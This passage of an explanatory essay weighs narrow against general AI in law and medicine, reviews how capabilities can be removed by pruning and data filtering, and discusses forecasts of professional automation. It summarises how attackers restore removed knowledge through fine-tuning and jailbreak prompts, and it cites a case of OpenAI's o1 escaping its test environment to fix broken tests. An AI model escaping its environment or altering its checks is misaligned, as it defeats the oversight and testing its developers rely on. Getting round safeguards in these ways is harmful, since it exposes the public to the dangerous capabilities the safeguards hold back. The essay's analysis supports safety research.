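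The missing test is to run Claude Opus 5 inside Doctorina's harness (third row of the table of checks). Nkansah and colleagues suggest swapping in stronger models but haven't tried it. Even if the harness accounts for all of Doctorina's success, that would be evidence for using written procedures rather than for building a medical model.

### Cheaper, faster or approved

A law firm can reasonably choose a specialist system that is no better at law than a general model if it costs less. A full-sized job in Tabular Analysis produces a million answers, so saving one cent per answer saves $10,000. At that scale, even a slightly worse model may be the right choice, as long as somebody checks the answers that matter.

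Domain tuning can also save computing power. Qwen3.5, the base model, averaged 71.2% on four groups of tests when it combined four attempts at each question. Thomson, the tuned model, averaged 71.9% with one attempt, at about a quarter of the running cost. Part of Thomson's advantage is therefore its lower cost, since the base model can nearly match its score with extra attempts.

General models can also be cheap. Franzone and colleagues estimated that marking all 471 court decisions would cost $84.46 with Claude Opus 5 and $1.07 with Gemma 4, which scored almost as high. Thomson's costs are low partly because Qwen3.5 uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so it needs less computing than its size suggests. A firm that wants to keep clients' documents on its own computers can also use an open general model.

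Regulatory approval favours specialist systems. In the United States and the European Union, software that analyses scans for diagnosis generally needs clearance or certification for a stated use. A hospital may therefore have to choose an approved fracture detector over a general model that reads X-rays just as well. A general model is harder to approve because it has no single use to test and its developer may replace it within months. To get approval, a detector's maker has to submit evidence that it works for its stated purpose. But regulators don't require it to beat the newest general model, so it can stay approved long after a general model has overtaken it.

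## Can safety strategies rely on narrow AI?

Safety strategies can rely on narrow AI for some scientific problems, but probably not yet for the work of a doctor or a lawyer. The systems that do best at that work are mostly general models or products built on them. Even a product that does only legal work can run on a model that is also very good at breaking into computers. Researchers have had more success keeping one dangerous subject out of an otherwise general model, though that protection weakens when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the input.

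The idea is that a program that can only read scans can't plan a cyberattack, so a society could use many narrow programs to get better medicine, science and legal advice without building anything that is good at everything. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adds that narrow systems may be easier to understand and verify, and suggests that they would lack the broad skills needed to act independently in the world.

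### Three versions of the idea

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, preferred to think of AI systems as services, and objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a contract by noon would qualify, unlike running a company indefinitely. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection of services. Companies could still sell agents, meaning systems that act on their own to pursue goals, but Drexler denied that agents were "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*).

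This is mostly an account of how AI could develop, and it doesn't depend on a ban. It barely covers foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers now adapt to many jobs, and it left some readers picturing a separate model for each task. Companies sell AI as bounded services today, but one general model often provides thousands of them.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, last revised March 2025) wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. He worries about the combination of these traits. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he defines the "Tool AI" he would build instead by its autonomy, generality and capability. His narrow example is AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. But Tool AI doesn't have to be narrow. A general model that answers a doctor's questions and takes no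 actions might also be acceptable.

The third proposal is *A Narrow Path*, by the nonprofit ControlAI. The title refers to humanity's route past superintelligence, not to narrow AI as such. The first phase consists of laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and the second adds international institutions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder discusses the benefits of narrow AI and argues against AI that improves itself.

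The success of general models challenges Drexler's view the most, because his view depends on what people will build if left alone. Aguirre and ControlAI want laws because they already expect the market to produce the systems they fear.

### What narrowness costs

The general-capability view implies that the best medical system may also be the best general system, in which case a hospital that insists on a narrow one provides worse care. Suppose a narrow system correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 difficult patients and a general one diagnoses 86. The hospital would be under pressure to switch, both from the families of the six patients the general system would have diagnosed and from competitors already using it. Law firms and governments would face similar pressure to use general systems.

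The wins for specialist systems do little to answer this objection, because most were wins for narrow products built on general models. Doctorina runs on OpenAI's models, and Harvey's product uses models from several developers. Thomson had its own legal training, but it started as a general model and kept most of its ability to code. That won't matter to a firm that only wants good legal work, but none of these systems provides a model that is incapable of anything else.

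AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is a better counterexample. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses protein folding to illustrate high intelligence in a narrow domain. The problem suits a narrow system unusually well because the input is always a sequence, the output is always a structure, and laboratories had already worked out many structures for the system to learn from. Looking for a fracture on an X-ray is a similar task.

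Legal work is much less clearly bounded. The question about the refrigerated trailers involved a lease, a warranty and a bankruptcy, and the lawyer also had to understand why a trucking company would care about a broken compressor. Even a model built only for legal work would need a good deal of knowledge about the ordinary world. Narrow AI therefore seems more promising for particular tasks within a profession than for the whole profession.

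A narrow system doesn't always have to be the best, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* points out that people often ask chatbots for simple facts, summaries or ideas, which don't require state-of-the-art intelligence. A system that reliably looks up drug doses is good enough even if a more capable one exists. This argument is less convincing for a lawsuit, where the other side may be using a more capable system.

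Regulation could remove some of the competitive pressure. Aguirre's precedents include nuclear technologies and human bioengineering, where governments have limited what anyone may do. If every hospital had to use narrow systems, none would lose patients to a rival with a general model. But the six patients in the example would still go undiagnosed, and any country that broke an international agreement to use narrow systems would gain an advantage. A larger performance gap would make the agreement harder to keep.

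Inspectors also need to be able to measure whatever the rules limit. Some proposals for an international agreement would cap the computing power used in training and track the chips. Such a cap restricts a model's size more directly than its range of subjects, so developers might respond by building smaller general models. Those would suit someone worried about superintelligence, but they wouldn't be narrow AI.

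*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that narrow models have a safety advantage in medicine, law and finance, whatever happens with superintelligence. It argues that a model trained in one domain can't handle unfamiliar problems, so it should be less likely to answer them confidently and wrongly. The radiology results cast doubt on this, because the models trained for medicine were often confidently wrong. They weren't the single-domain models the paper describes, but their results show that specialist training doesn't automatically teach a model when to decline.

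*RADE* (2026) is more cautious. It warns that a domain model may be excellent on familiar material but brittle just outside it, and recommends keeping a way to pass cases to "a broader model or a person". A strict version of the narrow strategy would rule out the broader model, so hospitals would have to keep enough doctors to take the cases their narrow systems couldn't handle.

### Tools that become agents

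The essayist Gwern raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One way to make AI safe is to let it only classify, predict or advise, and have a person approve and carry out every action. Gwern argued that an agent would outcompete such a tool for two reasons. An agent saves the time a person would spend approving each step. It can also learn and reason better by choosing which data to look at, which calculations to run and when to stop.

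Later evidence supports the second reason. Models did far better on Vals AI's legal research questions when they could search. A model that decides what to search for, opens a document and then searches again is already taking a series of actions, though fairly harmless ones. A rule against all agency would prohibit this, and lawyers would get much worse answers.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their engineers intend. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It also points out that customers want agents, which is a reason to expect more of them without any theory about what training does to a model.

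Neither argument shows that narrow AI will become broad. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, so it has some agency, but only on a Go board. The arguments are a bigger problem for general models that are supposed to stay passive, which Aguirre's definition appears to allow. A general model may learn most of its skills by predicting text, without agency, and a customer can then turn it into an agent by connecting it to a harness. A regulator who relied on models staying passive would have to control the harness as well as the model.

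### A legal product with a broad model inside

Astra for Law is a narrow product built on a general model, which at launch was GPT-6 Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra was also OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework for classifying dangerous capabilities. Adding an index of court decisions doesn't remove the model's knowledge of hacking.

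OpenAI instead restricts who can use GPT-6 Astra and what it will do for them. The model went to customers in a program called Daybreak before its wider release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The legal product was initially open only to selected US firms through a scheme called Trusted Access, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI brings GPT-6 Astra to legal industry with tools for law firms*.

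These restrictions may work well against a curious paralegal, but they are less reassuring against someone who steals the model or finds a way around its refusals. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews the research on such safeguards and concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Attackers can bring it back by fine-tuning the model (training it further) or with prompts designed to defeat its refusals. The classifiers that companies use to screen inputs and outputs have also failed against attacks that took little effort to find.

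### Carving a narrow model out of a broad one

The legal product would be safer if its model had never been able to hack, or had lost the ability. Michaud and colleagues studied both possibilities, starting with whether a network can learn a narrow skill without broad training.

Researchers gave small neural networks strings of 0s and 1s. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to say whether the number of 1s in four particular positions was odd or even. A fifth task asked the same question about all 16 positions. Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the fifth, while none of the 40 trained on the fifth alone learned it, even after two billion examples. Broad training probably helps because the network first learns the four simple answers and then only has to combine them.

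If legal reasoning is built from simpler skills in the same way, a model trained only on law might never learn it properly. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to be trained on internet text. Court opinions also contain plenty of simple reasoning, so a legal model might learn the simpler skills from them.

The other approach, called pruning, is to train a broad network and then cut away the parts that the narrow task doesn't need. This is harder when skills share artificial neurons, as they often did in the researchers' small networks. After they pruned a network as much as they could while keeping one skill, a little training could often bring back part of another skill they had wanted to remove. In their example, they fixed this by adding a penalty during training that pushed the network to use fewer neurons.

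They also pruned a language model with about a billion parameters to specialize it in Python code, then briefly trained it further to recover lost performance. This took less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. Surprisingly, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so there was no obvious set of "Python neurons" to keep. They did not test whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities, which a safety regulator would most want to know.

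Pruning also requires somebody to build the broad model first. That is fine if the danger comes from releasing the broad model to the public. But if the model could act against its developers, as ControlAI fears a superintelligence might, it could do so before they prune it.

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's abilities are a large collection of separate skills or come from a single unified algorithm, which is close to the question about expertise. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to transfer only the legal ones, but if they come from a single algorithm, it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. These possibilities resemble the "contingent" and "deep" explanations that Epoch AI gave for correlated test scores. Strong narrow AI would therefore probably be easier to build if professional skill is specialized.

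### Leaving a subject out

Filtering is a more modest approach, in which developers remove text on a dangerous subject before training. Rathi and Radford tested it on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a subject like weapons. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming for models that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew biology.

A filter can drop whole documents or only the medical words and phrases in them. Dropping only the words and phrases worked much better. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only to about one-thirtieth. With either filter, the models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

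So a model can answer biology questions and read well for its size, yet fail a medical exam because its training data excluded medicine. This supports treating domain knowledge as a separate part of expertise, at least in small models. A much larger model might be able to infer some medicine from biology, although filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew.

This still isn't narrow AI. Rathi and Radford removed one subject and kept the rest. To build a medical specialist, a developer would have to remove nearly everything except medicine without damaging the general skills that medicine depends on.

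*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text that could be relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, including many harmless ones, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the hazardous subject, with no apparent loss on unrelated questions. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards, applied after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

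That is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps isn't a lot for a determined attacker with the right equipment. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also far weaker than commercial ones, and they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and similar tests. They didn't test whether anyone could use that knowledge to do something dangerous.

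### Handing it back

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was supplied. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. With the abstract in their input, the filtered models answered well, so they could still use facts they had not learned in training.

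The same ability that lets a model use retrieved documents to help lawyers also lets it use hazardous documents. If professional work is mostly general capability plus accessible knowledge, filtering hazardous information out of a highly capable model's training data offers little protection against anyone who has the right documents.

The experiment doesn't show that the whole capability comes back, because each question needed only one short passage, which the researchers had already found. In practice, a model that has never read about a subject may not know what to search for, just as a model that had never heard of finance leases would struggle with the trailers. It might also fail to combine what it found. And some of the skill may be tacit, like knowing how to get a laser to work, so no document would supply it. If the specialized-expertise view is right, an automated lawyer will be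 harder to build, but so will an automated weapons expert, which is good for safety.

O'Brien and colleagues also defend filtering by arguing that if a search tool can find the information, a person could search for it too, so the model may not add much. That seems right for a single fact, but less persuasive for a project that would take a person months of reading.

The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped models from answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences, alone or combined, stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant text in the prompt, which anyone who can download a model can do.

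A company that keeps its model on its own computers has more control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it could leave hazardous knowledge out of the model, put it in a separate database, and open that database only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. OpenAI similarly gives chosen law firms access to a legal index, but that index adds to a model that already has the dangerous skills.

Filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that it won't stop a model from being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, because neither depends on precise knowledge from a small set of documents. If this is right, filtering can make a model less useful to a terrorist, but it does much less to protect against a model that pursues its own goals.

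Hacking is a difficult case because a programmer needs to know how software breaks to fix it. Removing that knowledge from a general model would probably make it worse at programming, which few of OpenAI's customers would accept, though lawyers might. The final training run for Thomson was cheap enough that a separate model for one profession might be feasible, but Thomson Reuters kept the cost down by starting with a general model that could already code.

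## Should forecasts of professional automation follow the general trend or each profession?

A forecast for a profession should start from the general trend, because only the general trend provides dates, and then adjust for the profession. The trend is steep and fairly well measured, but almost entirely on software tasks. Nobody has established whether models are improving at the same rate in legal or medical work, and over several years the rate of improvement matters more than how far behind they are today. Even an accurate forecast of what models can do may be a poor guide to employment, as happened with radiology.

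### Dates without professions, professions without dates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known general trend. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

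Anyone who uses this trend to predict when models will do a lawyer's work relies on the general-capability view. If the same improvements make models better at both software and law, progress in one helps predict progress in the other. The strong correlations among written tests give this view some support.

The other method starts from the jobs. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, estimated how susceptible 702 US occupations were to automation. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to the rest, based on characteristics such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, scored individual tasks. They called a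 task exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time a person needed without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 19% of US workers could have at least half their tasks affected.

This method lets professions differ, in line with the specialized-expertise view, but it treats a job as a list of tasks with one-line descriptions. One task listed for lawyers is analysing the probable outcome of a case using knowledge of precedents. Like most benchmarks, this description leaves out the institutional part of the work, such as finding out about a deferred bonus.

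The scores also depend on what the raters think machines can do. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable, lawyers 3.5%, and physicians 0.4%. Over the next ten years, machines changed much more than the jobs did. Eloundou and colleagues then found that exposure tends to rise with pay, which puts many of the supposedly safe professions among the most exposed.

### How far to trust METR's trend

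METR's doubling times are more reliable than its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth at the recent pace.

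Some doublings may be harder than others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If other fields are similar, models might catch up quickly in a profession where their horizon is now a few minutes, and then slow down.

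A long horizon also implies less than people tend to assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. Even on these tasks, a model isn't always reliable below its horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

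METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set behind those figures. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on an expanded set, which includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

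Models may also improve more slowly at work that depends on judgment, such as legal advice, than at work like bookkeeping, because reinforcement learning works best where results are quick and easy to check. One round of poor results shows that models are behind on judgment, but not that they are improving at it more slowly.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and compared them with data on Tesla's driving software.

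| Field | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths and programming | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Computer use was about two years behind the first group but improving just as fast. According to Epoch AI, a typical task on one computer-use benchmark took a person less than two minutes, yet the best systems still completed only a little over 40% of the tasks. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, so it was falling further behind. Progress did not clearly slow down in any field.

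These estimates are noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so the researchers estimated the times, and one researcher timed himself on some of the maths problems. Benchmarks are also easy to score, so developers can easily train models on similar tasks, which may make progress look faster than it is on real work. Most importantly for the professions, METR notes that the benchmarks barely cover the key skills of management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the US. The comparison also includes no legal, clinical or financial work.

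### A fixed delay or a growing one

Suppose the best models have a 10-hour horizon in software and a 1-hour horizon in law. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, law is 3.3 × 4, or about 13 months, behind software, and the delay stays constant. If the legal horizon instead takes eight months to double, the delay keeps growing.

| Horizon reached | Software | Law, doubling every 4 months | Law, doubling every 8 months |
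|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Now | 13 months | 27 months |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 8 months | 21 months | 43 months |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 16 months | 29 months | 59 months |

At the slower rate, law reaches the 10-hour mark 27 months after software and the 160-hour mark 43 months after. Knowing only that the legal horizon is ten times shorter today isn't enough to tell which column to use.

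To find out, researchers would need a private set of legal tasks, timed on lawyers, that take from a few minutes to several weeks. They could then run models from the past few years on these tasks in the same harness, without waiting for new ones. Over a year of model releases, the legal horizon would have grown eightfold at the faster rate and 2.8-fold at the slower one. Fairly rough timing would suffice, because if every recorded time were double the true one, every model's horizon would be off by the same factor, so the growth rate would not change.

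Existing scores allow a much cruder estimate. When METR has only a model's overall score on a benchmark, it assumes this relationship:

success rate = σ(0.6 × log₂(horizon ÷ task length))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 0.6 is roughly the average steepness on METR's own tasks. Experts took an average of 1.37 hours on a sample of tasks from APEX-Agents, the test with project folders from banking, consulting and law. The best score of 24.0% in January 2026 then implies a horizon of about 22 minutes, and the 59.1% listed in late November implies about 2.1 hours. The implied horizon therefore doubled roughly every four months, the same rate as in software.

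This is weak evidence for the general trend. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, and the steepness comes from software. The estimate also combines three professions, so the rate in any one of them could be slower.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives contrary evidence, using figures OpenAI and Google published on how well models do their employees' work. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, models' performance on real work is falling further behind their benchmark performance even in AI research, where the general trend should apply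 best.

Some of the gap comes from how task times were measured. METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert in that exact area may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. Another possible cause, which a few months of data can't rule out, is that staff give harder work to better models. That would hold down the success rate for tasks of a given length even while the models improved.

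Forecasters disagree widely about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best models can do tasks that take 30 to 40 hours, while Naam thinks the figure for real research work is in minutes. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the speedup. The general trend may get steeper if METR is right, but if spending is the main cause, it could flatten when budgets stop growing.

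### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400 radiologists. Radiologists were using AI by then, and US regulators had authorized around a thousand medical devices that use it, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

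Hinton's forecast of AI capability was more accurate than people usually acknowledge. His estimate of five years was much too short, but by 2026, close to his outer limit of ten, a general model was nearly as accurate as radiologists on RadLE's difficult scans. His mistake was to infer how many radiologists a hospital needs from the ability to read scans alone. He later said he had been talking only about image analysis.

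Frey and Osborne's near-zero score for physicians predicted employment better than Hinton's remark did, but it was less accurate about what machines would learn to do. Their 94% score for accountants looks poor so far, since the US had about 1.3 million accountants and auditors in 2012 and more than 1.5 million in 2023. But they were estimating what would be technically possible, and their two-decade forecast period runs until 2033.

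Freelance work is a better test of the newer exposure scores, because few freelance jobs require a licence and clients can quickly switch to a chatbot. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). The scores correctly predicted the direction of the change, but 7% is a small drop for work that was supposed to be among the easiest to hand to a model. People's reluctance to try the technology can't fully explain why the drop was so small, since generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI.

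The researchers also found that a freelancer's education, job history, ratings and profile became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Professionals may therefore lose some of the premium for proven skill well before they lose the work. Some demand has also moved to AI-related projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for these projects, though both companies benefit from that conclusion.

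### Whole projects for paying clients

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests models on projects that freelancers sold, so it is closer to paid work than METR's tasks are. It contains 240 projects from 358 Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

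When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The newest scores, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That is a large rise in less than a year, but only part of it comes from better models. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project, while the new ones could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had a second agent to criticize their drafts. An agent that spent its full $150 budget on a $200 project would save the client at most $50.

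Models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything did slightly better. They couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finished some artwork and code in minutes that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't say that design has a time horizon ten times shorter than software, because time horizons mean very little for this kind of work. The alternative is to track the share of projects that clients would accept, but nobody knows what path that share will follow, and it has to level off before 100%.

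The index also suggests why AI might improve more slowly in some professions. The researchers built an AI judge, which estimated that clients would accept 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the human judges' figure. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge would have had to open the 3D file to see that the model was crude. Where checking the work takes nearly as much skill as doing it, developers can't easily get the cheap, accurate grades that helped models improve at coding.

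Even a score near 100% on the index would leave much professional work untested. The index excludes physical work, projects that involve direct contact with the client, and projects whose results take a long time to appear, which rules out most of medicine and litigation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index, GDPval and APEX-Agents to track real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that a model could take over a profession.

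### Why a capable model may not replace anyone

Suppose a radiologist spends 40% of her week reading scans and the rest doing procedures, talking to other doctors and teaching. Even if software read every scan instantly, she could handle only about 1.67 times as many patients (100 ÷ 60), because she would still have to do the other tasks herself.

Suppose software cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 40%. A hospital would need 40% fewer radiologists if demand stayed the same, but it would still need all of them if cheaper, faster scans led doctors to order two-thirds more. The hospital couldn't find out which will happen by testing the software.

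Liability reduces the saving further. If the software misses a tumour, the patient may sue, so the hospital may require a radiologist to check each scan and sign the report. If checking takes half as long as reading, the software saves 20% of her time instead of 40%, and she can handle only 1.25 times as many patients. A better model might justify dropping the check, but a regulator, an insurer or a court would have to agree.

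Licensing has a similar effect in law, where a model may be able to draft a court filing but can't appear before the judge. Client trust matters most where the work depends on what the client is willing to reveal, such as whether he is bluffing about a lawsuit. There is no reason to expect any of these obstacles to halve every four months, and they vary far more between professions than test scores do.

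Clients may also automate work before AI can do it as well as a professional. A client who can't afford a $2,000 contract review may accept a worse one for $5, and a company may prefer a passable translation today to a good one next week. The Upwork clients' greater attention to price is consistent with this.

### Combining the two methods

A combined forecast takes the date from the general trend and expresses the profession's differences as extra doublings. For the memo on the sales manager's non-compete, suppose the general 50% horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months.

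**Local knowledge** comes first, because METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers. The client's regular lawyer might write the memo in two hours, but an equally good lawyer who had never worked for the company might need eight. The right figure to use is eight hours, and a 16-hour horizon is one doubling longer than that.

The next adjustment is for the field. If the legal horizon is ten times shorter, that costs 3.3 doublings.

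The forecast also depends on the **reliability** required. By METR's formula, a model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. For 90% the tasks must be about a thirteenth as long, and for 99% about a two-hundredth. If the firm wants nine memos in ten to be right, rather than half, the model's 50% horizon must double 3.7 more times.

| Adjustment | Doublings | Months |
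|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour task, 16-hour general horizon | −1.0 | −4 |
| Legal horizon ten times shorter | +3.3 | +13 |
| 90% success instead of 50% | +3.7 | +15 |
| Total | 6.0 | 24 |

The model could write the memo to that standard in about two years, or four if the legal horizon takes eight months to double. If the general horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the two-year estimate would move by only five months. The firm's requirements matter more. If a lawyer checks every memo and a 50% success rate is good enough, the wait falls from 24 months to about nine.

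Missing inputs can't be converted into a number of doublings in a model's horizon. A model that can't open the personnel files won't find the deferred bonus, however long its horizon becomes. That part of the forecast depends on when the company grants access, just as a forecast for physical examinations depends on when somebody builds a good enough sensor. The forecaster has to estimate those dates separately from the trend and use whichever date comes last.

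The general trend is more useful for forecasting the automation of some jobs than others. A tax preparer who files simple returns works from standard documents, and software can check much of the result, so the trend is probably a good guide to when a model could do the work. A trial lawyer has to follow unwritten local norms, gets slow and ambiguous feedback, and must be licensed to appear before a judge. For the lawyer's work, the trend gives little more than the earliest plausible date.
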